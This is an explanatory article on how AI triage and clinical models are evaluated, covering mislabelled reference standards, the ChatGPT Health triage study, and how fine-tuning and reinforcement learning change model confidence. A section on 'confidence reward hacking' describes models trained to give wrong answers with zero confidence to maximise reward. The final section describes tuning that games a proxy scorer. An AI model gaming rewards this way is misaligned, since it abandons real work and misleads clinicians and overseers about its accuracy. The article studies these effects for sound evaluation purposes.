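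In the study, nurses under-triaged 60.9 percent of the patients who needed a life-saving step within an hour. But they placed about three-quarters of those under-triaged patients at level 2, where staff usually see patients within minutes. The more worrying group is the rest, whom nurses placed at levels 3 to 5. They were about 4,000 people, or 14.1 percent of all the patients who needed a life-saving step within an hour.

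In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 nurses at four Swiss hospitals rated written cases and got 59.6 percent of them right. They under-triaged 26.8 percent and over-triaged 13.6 percent, whereas over-triage was the more common error in the Californian data. Mirhaghi (2023) points to a similar conflict in *Informative triage scales may be superior to non-informative ones*. A French comparison based on reference scenarios found high under-triage of critically ill patients, while several earlier studies found mostly over-triage.

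The nurses and countries differ, but the mix of cases may also explain part of the reversal. Nobody can over-triage a level 1 case or under-triage a level 5 case, so a set of cases with many emergencies leaves more room for under-triage. Definitions matter too. Sax and colleagues cite earlier estimates of mis-triage with the same index that range from 12 to 45 percent. A vendor's claim that a model "beats the nurses' error rate" therefore means very little unless the model and the nurses triaged the same patients and were judged by the same standard.

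### A model calibrated to nurses' mistakes

Hospitals record a nurse-assigned triage level for nearly every patient, so these levels are the easiest labels to train and test on, but they can be wrong. In an invented example, 200 people who take insulin arrive feeling weak and faint over a year, and 40 of them turn out to need a critical treatment. The nurses recognise 20 of the 40 and assign them level 2. They assign level 3 to everyone else, including the other 20 who need critical treatment.

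Model A learned from the nurses' levels and gives each of these patients a 10 percent chance of belonging at level 1 or 2. Model B learned from the treatments and gives each of these patients a 20 percent chance. The hospital tests both models on the next year's patients, who have the same pattern of illness and see nurses with the same habits.

| Test | Model A (score 10%) | Model B (score 20%) |
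|---|---|---|
| Observed rate by nurse level | 10% | 10% |
| Brier score against nurse level | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Observed rate by critical treatment | 20% | 20% |
| Brier score against critical treatment | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Escalated at a 15% threshold | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

Measured against the nurses' levels, Model A is perfectly calibrated and Model B overstates risk by a factor of two. A hospital using this test would choose Model A and escalate none of the 40 patients. Model B would escalate all 40, along with 160 others. That is four needless reviews for each justified one, and a 15 percent threshold allows up to 5.7.

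A larger test wouldn't help, because the 20 patients whom the nurses missed look the same in the data as correctly labelled non-urgent cases. Another ten thousand records labelled the same way would only make the wrong answer more precise. The hospital would need information that the nurses' levels don't contain, such as what later happened to a sample of patients with low scores.

The Californian figures give a rough idea of the size of the distortion. Nurses there assigned level 1 or 2 to 65.9 percent of patients who needed critical treatment and to 16.6 percent of those who didn't. If r is a patient's real chance of needing such treatment, and nurses make errors at the same rates for everyone, then

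chance of a nurse assigning level 1 or 2 = 0.659 × r + 0.166 × (1 − r)

A model perfectly calibrated to the nurses would give 18 percent to a patient whose real risk is 2 percent, and 36 percent to one whose real risk is 40 percent. A patient certain to need critical treatment would score only 66 percent. Scores would be too high for patients whose real risk is below about 33 percent and too low for those above it.

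In that simple version, the patients stay in the right order, so a correction based on outcomes could repair the scores. But real nurses under-triage some groups more than others. Sax and colleagues found that the risk of under-triage was 30 percent higher for patients taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug, and 18.5 percent higher for Black patients than for White patients, after adjusting for other characteristics. A model that learns these errors puts some groups too low in the queue, and no single correction applied to everyone's score can restore the right order.

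### Health cost in place of health need

The classic case of a substitute label comes from long-term care. Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra nursing and appointments. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The health system used the algorithm's score as a measure of need, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs.

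The score was well calibrated to predict cost for both Black and White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year on average and White patients $34,059. But the score was a poor measure of health. At the score where the system automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

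The two results are compatible because equally sick patients didn't receive equal amounts of care. Black patients generated $1,801 less in yearly costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues link this gap to barriers to access and to how Black patients fare in their dealings with the health system. A more accurate cost model would have reproduced the gap more closely. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

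They also trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions. Predictive performance changed much less. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs under the cost model and 12.1 percent under the chronic-conditions model.

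Doctors could have corrected some of this, since they saw further information on many patients before deciding whom to enrol. But 19.2 percent of the patients they enrolled were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3 percent expected from random selection among patients with similar scores. So a hospital shouldn't assume that staff will notice and correct for a badly chosen label.

### Answers copied from another algorithm

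Counting how often an update agrees with the version it replaces is quick, but it does not show whether the update is more or less accurate. Suppose the old version made the right yes-or-no decision about escalation in 90 percent of cases, and the new version agrees with it in 90 percent of cases. The new version is right 100 percent of the time if every disagreement corrects an old mistake, but only 80 percent of the time if every disagreement introduces a new one.

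A public test's reference answers may also come from an older algorithm without this being obvious. In MedCalc-Bench, language models read a patient's notes and calculate a standard medical score, sometimes one that informs triage or admission. Its creators used GPT-3.5 to match notes with questions and GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts, then computed the reference answers with scripts. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the first release in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. They found that GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin in one case and that a script had counted part of a coma score twice in another.

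In the audit, a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first checked each of the 1,047 test answers five times, and at least four of the five checks flagged an error in 26.6 percent of them. Five fresh runs then recalculated every score without access to the original answer and reached a firm result for 887 questions. For 220 of those, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5 percent, and another 66 had no computable answer. At least 27 percent of the full test set is therefore probably wrong or incomputable. Physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed questions, and their answers matched the new labels 74 percent of the time and the original ones 20 percent of the time. The researchers picked these questions for their large disagreements, so the 20 percent isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark.

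The bad labels made good models look worse. Four leading models scored between 62.5 and 69.4 percent against the original labels, and the same responses scored 16 to 23 points higher against the repaired ones. Bad labels also affected training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the repaired ones. Both started at 28 percent on the physicians' 50 questions. The copy trained on the original labels reached 38.4 percent, and the other reached 51.9 percent.

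That gap is probably near its maximum, since these were the questions where the labels differed most. On the 887 questions the gap was 8.7 points, and even that comparison favours the second copy, because the same procedure produced its training labels and the test labels. The audit is also limited because only one physician reviewed each disputed question, and five runs of one model can all make the same error.

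*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026), a separate audit, supports the main finding. Krohn-Grimberghe fixed more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators and found that giving two models the specification of each calculator raised their accuracy from about 52 percent to between 81 and 85 percent, with no training. He concludes that the benchmark mostly measures memory for formulas and arithmetic. If so, it would measure little of a model's clinical judgement even if every label were correct.

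### ChatGPT Health and expert consensus

Written cases let researchers test emergencies without endangering anyone, and a panel can agree on the right answers in advance. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, is the most widely discussed test of this kind. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios across 21 clinical fields. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results or vital signs. They then varied the patient's race and gender, barriers to care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. With two settings for each of these four details, they tested the 60 cases under 16 conditions and collected 960 responses.

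Each prompt required one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct levels using guidelines from 56 medical societies. Half the cases had one correct level and half had an acceptable range of two. The study's *Peer Review File* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians' agreement was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. But all three co-wrote the study, and one had compiled the guidelines for the others. The high figure shows that they applied the same material consistently, though another group of doctors might have chosen different levels.

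Errors clustered at both ends of the scale. Among cases with one correct level, the tool under-triaged in 52 percent of its responses to emergencies, always choosing the 24-to-48-hour level, and over-triaged in nearly 65 percent of its responses to cases suitable for home care. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the tool told none of those home-care patients to go to the emergency room. Adding objective findings cut over-triage of the home-care cases from 95.3 to 34.4 percent. It didn't reduce under-triage of emergencies, which was 46.9 percent without the findings and 56.2 percent with them, a difference that chance could explain.

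Where two levels were acceptable, 96 percent of responses gave one of them. In these borderline cases, reassurance from a friend or relative raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3 to 13.3 percent, though only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect, but the data were too limited to rule one out. In an additional test, the tool's crisis-line banner appeared for only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts.

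Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 percent in their prompts. The rating averaged 79.3 percent for correct answers and 76.1 percent for wrong ones. After they adjusted for case difficulty, higher confidence was no longer associated with higher accuracy.

### The dispute over the 52 percent

The 52 percent error rate comes from 33 errors in 64 responses to just four cases, which covered two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. One peer reviewer objected that if the 16 conditions barely change the answers, the 960 tests aren't really separate. The researchers had by then tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the tool got all 128 responses right, possibly on a later build. Pooling both sets would give 33 errors in 192 responses, or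 17 percent, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose to write.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports the company's argument that the tool is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, had argued in their replies to reviewers that complete and well-organised cases probably make the tool look better than it is, because real patients leave things out.

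In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 60 published cases. With the original prompts, the models under-triaged the four emergency cases in 17 percent of responses. The rate was 50 percent when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose. It was 21 percent when the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with a single letter.

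The 50 percent figure makes the prose answers look more alarming than they were. A typical one told the patient with possible ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. Two language models acting as judges assigned each answer one of the four levels, and they scored this one as "within 24 to 48 hours". Part of the change may still be real, since the tested models wrote new answers for each format and may have given different advice.

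These results don't show that later models are safer than ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test the product, and they used only one of the 16 conditions. Under that condition, ChatGPT Health had missed one of four emergencies, which is too few cases for a comparison. They also narrowed their earlier claim. In a first, smaller study, letting the model answer in prose had helped. GPT-5.2 sent an asthma patient to the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. On the original cases, the effect was reversed. The answer format can therefore change the result substantially, so a hospital comparing a model before and after tuning should keep the format and the grading method fixed.

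The deeper disagreement is about the asthma label. Ramaswamy told NBC News, in remarks quoted by Medical Economics, that any doctor would send that patient to the emergency room. The physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that this was the only defensible choice for someone who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. One reviewer isn't enough to overturn three, but the error count depends heavily on who is right. If the 24-to-48-hour level were also acceptable for asthma, 28 of the 33 errors would disappear, leaving 5 errors in 32 responses (16 percent) for the remaining emergency cases.

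A British trial with 1,298 adults gives some reason to doubt that conversation would help. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that chatbots given complete written scenarios identified 95 percent of the conditions and recommended the right management 56 percent of the time. When participants described the same scenarios in live conversations, those figures fell to 34 and 44 percent, no better than for people using a search engine. Participants often left out information the chatbot needed, and small changes in the wording of their questions could produce very different advice.

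## How fine-tuning changes a language model's confidence

Suppose a hospital has chosen a reference standard, and a language model recommends level 2 for the man with chest pressure. There are three common ways to get a confidence score for that answer.

*Token probabilities* are the probabilities the model assigns, at each step, to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software can combine the probabilities of the chosen tokens into a score. Multiplying them gives long answers low scores, since ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, so many methods take an average. A *stated confidence* is a number or word that the model writes when asked for one, like the percentages in the ChatGPT Health test. *Agreement* is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. If it answers "level 2" in seven runs out of ten, the score is 0.7.

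A model's token probability, stated confidence and consistency across repeated samples can differ widely for one answer. The token "2" might have a probability of 0.95 while the stated confidence is 80 percent and 70 percent of repeated samples give the same answer. Fine-tuning can change each measure by a different amount, so a hospital has to validate the one its software uses.

### When the case arrives in pieces

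Patients rarely present all the facts at once. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this problem and used it to test 27 ways of scoring confidence. Ten used token probabilities, thirteen used agreement, and four involved asking the model about its own answer. The 583 cases came from synthetic patient records, doctor–patient dialogues and medical licensing questions. The models received 1 percent of each case (a single exchange or sentence), then 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent, and gave a diagnosis at every stage.

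In an illustration from the paper, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the chatbot diagnoses appendicitis with a confidence of 98. When the patient mentions watery diarrhoea, the chatbot switches to a urinary tract infection with a confidence of 95. In the better version, it starts with a confidence of 60, asks more questions, and reaches 90 for gastroenteritis after learning that the patient's wife and daughter fell ill after the same lunch.

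No source of confidence was best on every dataset. Some methods that question the model did better on the synthetic records and the dialogues but markedly worse on the licensing questions. Ren and colleagues suggest that specialist vocabulary and the uneven frequency of diagnoses disturb token probabilities and agreement. They also note that a diagnosis can fit everything known so far while the deciding fact is still missing. Their method, MedConf, therefore retrieves a description of the suspected disease and checks which of its symptoms the patient has reported, contradicted or not mentioned. On the synthetic records, with Llama 3.1, its AUC was 0.129 above the average of the other 27 methods, though that average includes some weak methods.

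The benchmark tests how well confidence ranks diagnoses and how closely confidence correlates with accuracy. It does not test calibration or compare models before and after tuning. Still, it gives a hospital a reason to repeat its own before-and-after test on incomplete records, because triage usually happens before blood results arrive.

### 216 comparisons before and after tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on recorded answers. The broadest test of it, *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), includes no medical tasks. The paper covers 216 combinations of six language models, three tasks (English–Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics) and twelve confidence scores. The scores use token probabilities, agreement among a model's answers to the same prompt, or both. To get varied answers for the agreement scores, the researchers randomly switched off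 parts of the network.

Their measure is the *prediction-rejection ratio*, or PRR. It discards answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

Suppose three of four triage answers are right, and the wrong one has the second-lowest confidence. If answers are rejected from least to most confident, the share of right answers among those left starts at 0.75, falls to 0.67 after the first rejection, and is 1 after the second and third. These values average 0.854, compared with 0.75 for random rejection and 0.9375 for perfect rejection. The PRR is the gain over random rejection divided by the largest possible gain, or 0.104 / 0.1875 = 0.56. The paper calls the PRR a measure of calibration, but like the AUC it depends only on how the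 answers are ordered by confidence.

After tuning, PRR was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 statistically significant). The paper concludes that fine-tuning changes confidence substantially and that nobody can predict the direction of the change from the untuned model.

However, the near-even split is partly an artefact. For several of the twelve scores, a higher value means less confidence, and the researchers didn't reverse these scores before counting. For the BART model on reading comprehension, the PRR of average token probability rose by 0.626 and that of average token entropy (a measure of spread) fell by 0.638. The researchers counted one improvement and one deterioration, although both changes describe the same improvement. A higher average token probability does mean more confidence, and its PRR rose in 13 of the 18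 combinations of model and task. Four of the five falls were in mathematics.

Of the 216 changes from the untuned model, 90 were significant in one direction or the other. But an untuned model often isn't performing the task yet, which makes it a poor baseline. PRR was worse in the finished model than after the first pass through the training data in 110 combinations, though only two of those declines were significant. It could still fall by as much as 0.290 between one pass and the next. The number of training examples, from 100 to 2,000, made a significant difference in 31 combinations, or 13 when the number of training steps was held constant. A hospital that validates one version can't assume the result still holds if the vendor trains the model a little longer.

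In the same paper, the token probabilities of individual answers tended to rise with training whether or not the answers improved. For Llama 3.1 on reading comprehension, confidence rose while quality fell in 51 percent of cases, and the reverse happened in 12 percent. In one example, the untuned model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. After tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70. One likely reason is that token probabilities also reflect how closely a text resembles the training data. The two had a small correlation on two of the three tasks.

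For scores based on agreement between repeated answers, they report the opposite tendency, towards underconfidence. Their example of such a score is a variance, which falls as the answers become more alike. If they also did not reverse its sign here, some of the reported loss of confidence is actually an increase in agreement.

### A study in which supervised tuning helped

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, reached a much more favourable result. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same data using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO (a common form of reinforcement learning, explained below) or DPO (which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers). The seven benchmarks covered general knowledge, news classification, reading and school mathematics.

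| Version of the model | Accuracy | AUC of confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised tuning improved both the ranking and the calibration. The table shows degradation only in DPO's ranking, although according to the abstract both GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". ECE also fell with both methods, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the rise in accuracy, since more right answers bring accuracy closer to the overconfident scores. The starting model had already been through GRPO during its original development. The experiment therefore shows that supervised tuning can repair a reward-trained model, but it is weaker evidence of how reward training affects a model that has had none.

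This result and the 216 comparisons are compatible because the two studies tuned different things. Xie and colleagues used the probability of the chosen label as the confidence score. For open questions, they instead asked the model in a follow-up prompt whether its answer was correct, then divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Their training data included these follow-up questions with the right replies, so the tuning directly trained the confidence score. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, the scores were by-products of training on translations and answers. The studies also used different measures, since ECE tests calibration and PRR doesn't. A vendor's statement that a model has "had supervised fine-tuning" is therefore little evidence about its confidence unless the vendor also says whether the confidence was part of the training.

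Xie and colleagues also tested the models in a system that looked up extra documents whenever confidence was below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25.0 to only 30.6 percent, because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. With the supervised version, the share rose from 1.6 to 83.5 percent. If a triage system with scores like the starting model's sent too many cases to nurses, moving the threshold would hardly help.

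### Why rewarding correct answers raises confidence

Suppose 100 training notes look the same to the model. The correct triage level is 2 for 70 of the patients and 3 for the other 30, because of facts that nobody wrote down. The model gives level 2 a probability of p and level 3 a probability of 1 − p.

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of −ln(probability given to the recorded answer), which here is

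loss = −0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, 0.61, at p = 0.7. It rises to 1.39 at p = 0.99 because the 30 patients at level 3 add much more to it. A model therefore minimizes this loss by being as confident as the data justify, which is Xie and colleagues' theoretical argument for supervised tuning. The argument assumes that the training data represent the patients the model will later see and that the labels are right, but the levels nurses assign are often wrong.

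Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one maximises

expected reward = 0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4 × p

The expected reward keeps rising with p, the model's probability of answering level 2, until p = 1, rather than peaking at 0.7. At p = 1, the model always answers level 2 and is right 70 percent of the time. Its token probability and its agreement over repeated runs are then both 1, which is higher than its accuracy.

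GRPO moves towards that end in small steps. The model answers a question several times, and a checker marks each answer. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. A correct answer gets the same value whether the model had given it a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. Once all eight answers are correct, every value is zero, so the reward does not push the probability back down.

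High confidence does no harm when a question has one right answer and the model has learned it. But on new cases, the model can still put nearly all the probability on one answer, even when that answer is wrong.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, show why the ranking can also get worse. They rewrite the GRPO update as a sum over pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The reward difference in each pair is 1, so a pair in which the correct answer already has much higher confidence gets the same weight as a pair in the wrong order. In their mathematics experiments, accuracy rose during GRPO while the AUC of confidence fell. Their method instead weights each pair by its confidence gap. With its simplest setting, a correctly ordered pair two units apart in average log-probability gets a weight of 0.12, and a pair two units apart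 in the wrong order gets 0.88. This improved the AUC by up to 15 percent over GRPO, with similar or better accuracy.

### What happened to one model's confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the rise in confidence in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME24, a set of contest questions. Average confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its standard deviation fell from about 0.08 to 0.03, which leaves little variation for a threshold to use.

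It is less clear whether the model also became more overconfident. Its accuracy on AIME24 rose from 27.5 to 42.5 percent, more than its confidence did, so the average gap between the two would have narrowed slightly. Ma and colleagues base their case on the *positive calibration error*, a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. In their results table, its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 over the same benchmarks.

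Those numbers can't all be right. The positive error leaves out some of the bins that ECE includes, so it can't be larger than ECE on the same answers and bins, but the positive error is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.248. The increase in the positive error is therefore weak evidence. The AUC of the token-based confidence fell from 0.796 to 0.749, which is consistent with the ranking problem described above.

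### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues argue that a single reward for accuracy and calibration sets up a conflict. Let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let φ be the confidence attached to an answer, and let c be the average of φ. The proof makes two assumptions: the model is overconfident on the question, and its correct answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. A calibration loss ℓ then increases with c, and the overlap between the direction that improves accuracy and the direction that improves calibration is

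overlap = −(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ)

Both factors after the minus sign are positive, so the overlap is negative. This means that making correct answers more frequent also makes high-confidence answers more frequent, which raises the average confidence of a model that is already too confident.

The proof uses a fixed accuracy target even though accuracy improves during training. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, with a confidence of 0.95 for the right ones and 0.85 for the wrong ones. Average confidence is 0.90, which is 40 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 60 percent with the same confidence scores, average confidence becomes 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91. The gap grows to 41 points when measured against the old accuracy of 50 percent, but shrinks to 31 when measured against the new accuracy. Updating the target as accuracy changes therefore removes the conflict for a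 loss based on the size of this gap. The proof also doesn't account for the general rise in confidence across all answers, which seems to be the larger practical problem.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether rewarding calibration lowers accuracy. When Ma and colleagues added a Brier-score term to the reward, accuracy on AIME24 was 32.8 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for GRPO with a stated confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of combined reward on other mathematics and reading questions in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. It lowered the accuracy of the model they tested most widely by at most about two percentage points.

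### Confidence as a bet

The Brier score is one way to make honest confidence pay. Another treats the stated confidence c as a bet on the answer:

reward = ln(c) if the answer is right, ln(1 − c) if it is wrong

A model that is right 60 percent of the time gets an average reward of −0.67 if it states a confidence of 0.6 and −0.98 if it states 0.9. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the model's accuracy, so the reward is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

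*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) applied the betting reward to real hospital records of patients with one of four abdominal diseases. The system has two parts that share weights. One proposes a diagnosis with a confidence score from 0 to 10, and the other decides whether to order another test or commit to a diagnosis. Training alternates between supervised fine-tuning for the diagnosis, the betting reward for the confidence score, and a further reward for reaching a correct diagnosis with inexpensive tests. The paper reports that training lowered the cost of testing. The records limit what the system can learn because they contain no results for tests a patient never had.

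### Confidence reward hacking

A proper measure rewards accurate confidence in whatever answer the model gives, so a model can receive a high reward for an answer that is certain to be wrong. If it writes "Unknown" with a confidence of zero, the answer counts as wrong, but the betting reward is ln(1) = 0, the highest possible, because the confidence is exactly right. A serious attempt with a 70 percent chance of success receives −0.61 on average, even if the model accurately states 70 percent confidence. Tan and colleagues use the term *confidence reward hacking* for cases where training leads the model to give wrong answers because that makes its low confidence correct.

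Their condition for a safe reward has two main parts. The correct probability must earn the most for any given answer, and a model that states it must earn more as its chance of being right goes up. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus the squared error of the confidence, an honest model with a chance p of being right earns

p − p × (1 − p) = p²

The expected reward always rises with p, the probability that the answer is correct, so a better attempt always earns the model more. If the squared error counts double, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model then earns more by giving up on a hard question than by trying to answer it.

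Tan and colleagues tested this on reading questions from which they had removed two source texts at random. The first three columns below follow from their formulas, and the last two give the measured accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) after training.

| Reward | Honest attempt, 30% chance | Honest attempt, 70% chance | Certain failure, confidence near 0 | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
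|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Squared error only | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness + squared error | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + double squared error | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + betting reward | −0.31 | 0.09 | 0 | 20.2% | 2.0% |

Accuracy collapsed where the theory predicted. Under the two mixed rewards that allow hacking, the relative loss was greatest on the hard questions. The effect varies with the task. With the double squared error, accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems but fell almost to zero on another.

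None of these experiments was medical, but the betting reward used for the abdominal patients has the same weakness when used alone. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also train the diagnosis with supervised examples, which counteracts this weakness. It is unclear whether that is always enough, particularly for rare or difficult presentations. After an update, a hospital can look for reward hacking by checking accuracy on its hardest cases and counting answers such as "unable to assess". An ECE close to zero does not rule out reward hacking, since a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence has an ECE of exactly zero.

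### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues propose DCPO, a method that trains a model's answers and confidence scores with separate rewards. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence score. The answer's tokens get a reward for correctness, and the confidence tokens get a reward for being close to a target. Each reward applies only to its own tokens, although both parts share the model's weights. The confidence reward therefore doesn't directly encourage wrong answers.

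The target confidence for each attempt is halfway between its result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the success rate of its group. If six of the eight attempts in a group are right, the target is 0.875 for the right ones and 0.375 for the wrong ones. The reward is the negative of the distance between the stated confidence and the target. Including the group's success rate makes the signal steadier than using the 1 or 0 alone.

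DCPO averaged 60.8 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 across the five mathematics benchmarks. Its accuracy was about the same as GRPO's. When the researchers instead trained both parts of the output on a joint reward, accuracy fell to 57.3 percent and ECE rose to 0.258. DCPO also worked on programming tasks.

Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward isn't proper. In the example, if the model can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, the calibrated confidence is 0.75, but stating 0.875 brings it closer to the target on average (0.125 away instead of 0.19). The reward therefore favours overconfidence on questions the model usually gets right and, by the same reasoning, underconfidence on those it usually gets wrong. The measured calibration was still good, but a hospital should check the whole calibration curve of a model trained this way.

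### CURA and clinical notes

*CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the Washington University project that Miller describes, is the most directly medical attempt to train confidence. Its models read a hospital note and return one probability, such as the risk of death within seven days of discharge. They are classifiers and don't write advice, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

CURA first fine-tunes a model on notes and outcomes, then freezes it and trains a set of small prediction layers on top. The second stage adds two terms to the training loss. The first penalises certainty in predictions that turn out wrong. For a patient with a predicted risk of death of 2 percent, this penalty is about 0.19 if the patient survives and 1.92 if the patient dies. The second term moves each prediction towards the event rate among patients with similar notes, with more weight where outcomes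 are mixed. If three of a patient's 20 nearest neighbours died, it moves the predicted risk towards 15 percent.

With BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical text, CURA lowered the Brier score and slightly raised the AUC on all five prediction tasks tested, compared with ordinary training of the same layers. For predicting death within seven days, the Brier score fell from 0.032 to 0.015 and the AUC rose from 0.852 to 0.892.

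That is an improvement, but 0.015 is still a poor score for such a rare event. Only 0.88 percent of these patients died within seven days, and a model that gave every patient that same risk would have a Brier score of 0.009. CURA also does worse than a constant prediction for death within 30 days (0.038 against 0.028) and for discharge within 12 hours (0.010 against 0.007). Its AUC for the two death predictions is about 0.89, so it ranks patients well, and the probabilities themselves must be inaccurate.

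A probable cause is the training loss, which gives extra weight to the rarer outcome. If the loss counted each death ten times, a model would minimize it by predicting a risk of about 9 percent for patients whose true risk is 1 percent. The paper doesn't include a calibration curve, which would show whether the predicted risks are too high.

Wang and colleagues also report a *false reassurance rate*, the share of patients with the event whose predicted risk and uncertainty were both below 0.1. CURA had the lowest rate on four of the five tasks. But the uncertainty is calculated from the predicted risk, and both are below 0.1 only when the risk is under about 1.3 percent. A model that gave every patient a risk of 2 percent would therefore have a false reassurance rate of zero, even though it could not distinguish patients who would have the event from those who would not.

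According to Miller, cases with low-uncertainty predictions are safer to triage automatically. The results support this relative to the other methods, since CURA missed fewer events at most levels of automation. However, all the notes came from one centre's past records, and nobody has yet tested whether clinicians make better decisions with these scores. The team plans to extend the work to broader patient populations and evaluate its benefits in healthcare settings.

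## Tuning against proxy scorers

CURA learned from what later happened to patients. Developers of a chatbot that advises people at home rarely have outcomes for its answers, so they often tune it against a proxy scorer instead. Suppose a hospital adopts the tuned chatbot and shows nurses the scorer's rating of each answer as a confidence score. The argument for distrusting that number has four steps:

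1. The scorer's ratings track accuracy on the answers that somebody checked.
2. Tuning moves the model towards answers that the scorer rates highly.
3. Some of those highly rated answers are wrong.
4. Errors therefore become more common among highly rated answers, and confidence taken from the ratings overstates accuracy.

In an invented example, a scorer rates 1,000 triage answers before tuning. It gives 400 of them a rating of 0.9, and 360 of those are right, exactly as the rating claims. Another 400 get 0.6, and 240 of those are right, again as claimed. Tuning then teaches the model to write in a style that the scorer favours. The answers that used to get 0.6 now get 0.9, although their recommendations haven't changed. The share of right answers at 0.9 is now

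(360 + 240) / 800 = 0.75

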